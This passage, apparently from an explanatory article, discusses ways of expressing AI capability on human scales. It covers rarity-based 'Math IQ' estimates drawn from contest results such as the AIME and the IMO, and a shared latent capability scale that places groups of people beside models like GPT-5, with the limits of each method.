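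Because the curves are hand-drawn, the site's bell curve doesn't come from a sample of people who took the same tests. Critics complained that the site had not explained how it validated the curves, and that one number can't describe such uneven abilities. GPT-4 Turbo's scores varied greatly with the choice of test. AI IQ put it at about 75, a stanine of 2, but its stanines on the Wechsler tests were 9, 9 and 1.

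### An IQ calculated from rarity

For lack of hard enough IQ tests, Canary Institute's August 2026 essay *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* counts how many people can match an AI system's achievement, then finds the IQ that would be equally rare in a normally distributed population. For mathematics, it uses US contest results and a birth cohort of about 4.1 million people. The AIME is a US contest for strong high-school students, and the IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad.

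| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math IQ" | First AI to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME | About 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | o1 (2024) |
| IMO team place | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| IMO gold medal | About 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Perfect IMO score | About 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Celia and dots-note 3.0 (2026) |

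Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0 got all 42 points under official grading in July 2026. Since 42 is the highest possible score, the essay treats 177 as a minimum.

The arithmetic is correct, but the resulting IQ measures how few people match an achievement, not how much better the achievement is. Like a normal curve equivalent, it depends only on rank. A one-in-a-million score always converts to an IQ of 171, even though that score is fairly close to the floor of the top band on the normal test described earlier and more than a thousand times the floor in the Pareto population.

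The IQ figure also changes with the difficulty of the exam. Gemini Deep Think won gold in 2025 with 35 points, one problem short of the perfect score of 42. By this method, solving the last problem adds about 6 IQ points because only about one gold medallist in ten gets a perfect score. If the hardest problem were easy enough for half the gold medallists to get full marks, a perfect score would convert to an IQ of about 173, even though a system that scored 42 on either exam might have the same ability.

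The count also depends on contest rules and on who chooses to compete. Each country can send only six students to the IMO. If the US could send twelve, a place on the team would score 168 instead of 170, though the original six would be no worse at mathematics. Many people who could do well never train for contests, so a result may be rare partly because few people pursue it. The method is more useful for estimating how hard it would be to find a person who could do the same work, as long as that work resembles contest problems.

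Rarity also can't be converted to an IQ when no person can match the system. About 8 billion people are alive, and a rarity of one in 8 billion corresponds to an IQ of about 195. The essay mentions an AI disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical claim that people had not managed to settle. No person had found that disproof, so it has no equivalent IQ.

Researchers could test gifted 12-year-olds with an exam for older students, but there is no more advanced group whose exam could test a system that beats the best adults. The essay suggests letting an AI system write questions that experts can't answer but whose answers they can easily check. One reader objected that such questions can be easy to invent, because a person can start from the answer and work backwards. Another noted that asking people to reverse a hash (a scrambled code that is easy to compute but very hard to undo)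 would pass the test without showing any intelligence. Someone later suggested requiring that another AI system be able to solve the questions, but testers would then be comparing AI systems with each other again.

### Groups of people on a capability scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab took an approach that keeps distances as well as ranks. It started from the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and added groups of people as if they were AI models, using their published benchmark scores. People and AI systems then have latent-trait scores on the same scale:

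| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The table puts GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, much closer to a domain expert than to a top performer. It doesn't include the best current systems. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 4.53 and a slope of 1, the logistic curve predicts scores of 50% for the top performer, 15% for GPT-5, 12% for the domain expert and 2% for the average human. Percentiles could not have shown these gaps without a large sample of people. A system that passed the top performer could keep rising on this scale, as long as some benchmarks were still too hard for it.

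The groups don't represent fixed shares of the population, so they can't be converted into stanines. They are more like reference points, and their positions are uncertain. Most groups are based on only two to four scores. The top performer group is based on two: those of the best player on GeoBench, a geography benchmark, and a three-time IMO gold medallist on a set of mathematics problems. Studies also differed in how much time people had, what tools they could use and how well they were paid.

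A single scale also requires roughly the same tasks to be difficult for people and AI systems. The lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people and hard for AI systems. When it put them back, the average human was rated more capable than the domain expert. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests that were hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. Adding estimates for some of the missing scores put most expert groups back above the average human, but the average human's rating still seemed too high.

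From these positions, the lab predicted that AI would reach the top performer's level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval looks too narrow because two people's results set the target. The lab also advises caution because human data are sparse. A reader objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that it had compared accuracy only on closed-ended benchmark questions, which leave out the ambiguity, social context and prolonged work that real jobs involve.
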